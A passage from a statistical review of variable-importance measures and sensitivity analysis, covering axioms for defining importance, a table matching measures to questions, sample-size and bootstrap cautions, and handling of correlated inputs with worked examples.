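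The simulated effects are steady increases, which ξ detects poorly, so Spearman correlation would probably have been a better screen. On real data from 67,856 car insurance policies, the new procedure cut computing time from 11,534 to 2,748 seconds at one budget and lowered the test error by about 0.1%. It also changed how the data were split and skipped a search over other preparation steps, so these gains can't be attributed to the screen alone.

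### Defining importance before estimating it

*Variance-based importance measures for machine learning model interpretability* recommends choosing a measure according to how linear the problem is, how many inputs it has, how dependent they are on each other, and whether the aim is to detect influential inputs or rank them. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose a procedure in which the analyst defines the quantity to measure, then chooses an estimator, and finally adds a statistical guarantee, such as a limit on false discoveries, which simply keeping the ten highest scores would not provide.

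Their one requirement for the definition, the minimal axiom, is that an input has zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known. The total index meets this requirement under their assumptions about noise, and so do LOCO and restricted permutation, which estimate the same quantity under squared error. First-order indices and Shapley effects don't, because they can be nonzero for an unused input that is correlated with a used one.

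Free permutation also meets the axiom, even though it ignores how the inputs are related, because a perfect predictor doesn't use an input that adds nothing, so shuffling that input changes no predictions. A fitted model may use such an input. The axiom also requires that no input be an exact function of the others, so analysts have to remove or group duplicates first.

Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed that importance should not depend on the correlation between inputs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that this is not always desirable. In a model of house prices, for example, floor area and the number of rooms carry overlapping information, while the neighbourhood adds something new. Someone measuring each input's unique contribution would want correlation to lower the scores of area and rooms, but someone measuring how useful each input is for prediction would not.

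The minimal axiom is open to the same objection, because it denies credit to an input that could serve as a cheap stand-in measurement.

In simulations with ten correlated inputs and at least 50 random seeds, measures that satisfy the axiom gave an unused input a score of about zero, and different estimators of the total index agreed closely. The same measures gave the year no importance in bicycle rental data, but this is weaker evidence because nobody knows the year's true importance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore added an artificial input that was correlated with the real ones but had no effect. Reyero Lobo (2025) does the same with breast cancer data in *A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance*.

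### A measure for each question

| Question | Measure | Condition | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of many inputs deserve a closer look? | Spearman or PRCC for steady effects, ξ for other shapes | Important inputs show some effect without help from interactions | Scatterplots, then a refit without all the rejected inputs |
| Does raising an input raise the output? | Regression slope, partial correlation or PRCC | The effect keeps the same direction throughout the range | Scatterplot and bootstrap interval for the sign |
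| What share of the variance is due to an input? | Squared SRC if the model is nearly linear, otherwise first-order and total indices | Independent inputs, or an explicit rule for sharing credit | R², bootstrap interval, and scores for groups of correlated inputs |
| How much does this model rely on an input? | Permutation importance, or ALE if inputs are correlated | Predictions stay sensible at the altered values | Comparison of free and restricted shuffling |
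| Does the task need an input? | LOCO | No other input can replace it unnoticed | Retraining with new seeds, and leaving out whole groups |

### Sample size, resampling and groups

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% level, an analyst needs about (2.8/r)² runs, or 87 for a correlation of 0.3 and 784 for 0.1. A PRCC needs more runs because it also adjusts for the other inputs. Vizi and colleagues cite a minimum of four-thirds as many runs as inputs, which would be 182 runs for their 136 inputs. With that few runs, any PRCC below about 0.29 could easily arise by chance. They used 10,000 runs, which lowers the threshold to 0.02. Testing 136 inputs at the 5% level would still produce about seven false alarms if none of the inputs had any effect.

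To see how much a ranking depends on the particular rows in the sample, an analyst can bootstrap the rows and record which input in each pair ranks higher in each redraw. Two inputs that often swap places should count as tied. The ordinary bootstrap is unsuitable for a Latin hypercube sample because the rows are not independent draws. Generating several complete samples, as Helton and Davis did, is safer.

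The bootstrap also fails for ξ. Sampling with replacement duplicates rows, and the copies end up next to each other when the rows are sorted by input, so the jump in output rank between them is zero. An input unrelated to the output would then score about 0.37 rather than near 0. Sampling random subsets without replacement avoids this.

Checking whether another model would give the same ranking requires retraining with new seeds and different training rows, because resampling the test rows of one trained model doesn't show this. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Paillard and others that averaging the models' predictions and computing importance once is generally better than averaging the models' separate importance scores.

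Correlated inputs need a group score as well as individual scores, because each can look dispensable while the others remain in the model. Analysts can also test a measure by adding an artificial input and retraining the model. They create this input by predicting one real input from the others and adding fresh noise to the prediction. The artificial input contains no information about the output that the real inputs lack, so a LOCO score well above zero for it is a sign of estimation error.

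### When cheap coefficients are enough

Correlation, rank and partial correlation coefficients remain the right tool when a simulator is slow, its response is nearly linear or at least monotonic, and the analyst samples the inputs independently. A hundred runs can then give the signs and a rough order of the main effects, while total indices might need thousands. The analyst can use the same runs to draw scatterplots and compute R². If these show a poor fit or a curve that changes direction, the analyst can fit a metamodel to the existing runs before running the simulator again.

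Independent sampling is the wrong choice if the real inputs move together. *Sensitivity analysis of high-dimensional models with correlated inputs* (Kardoš, Edeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of energy markets, where the prices of liquid fuels and natural gas are closely correlated and account for most of the variance in total cost. Ignoring the correlation can understate the risk. If two costs each have a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2 when they are independent but 3.8 when their correlation is 0.9.

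Kardoš and colleagues express the correlated inputs in terms of independent variables, fit a polynomial to the simulator's output, and calculate variance shares and derivatives from the polynomial. They show that accounting for correlation can reverse the sign of a derivative. For example, suppose a company's profit is X1 − 2X2, where X1 is the oil price, X2 is the gas price, both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the oil price rises by 1 and the gas price stays the same, profit rises by 1. If the gas price also rises by 0.9, as the correlation implies it will on average, profit falls by 0.8.

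The variance shares depend on which input enters the transformation first. Oil accounts for 46% of the variance in profit if it enters first, because its share then includes all the variation common to the two prices, but only 14% if gas enters first. An analyst therefore has to report the order along with the result.

In this linear example, coefficients that take little computation are enough to show both the negative and the positive relationship, since oil has a Pearson correlation of −0.68 with profit and a partial correlation of 1. They would not be enough for a simulator with curves and interactions, but the polynomial method can require many more runs as inputs are added. Its basic number of runs is the number of terms in the polynomial, which for degree 3 is 286 with ten inputs and 23,426 with fifty.
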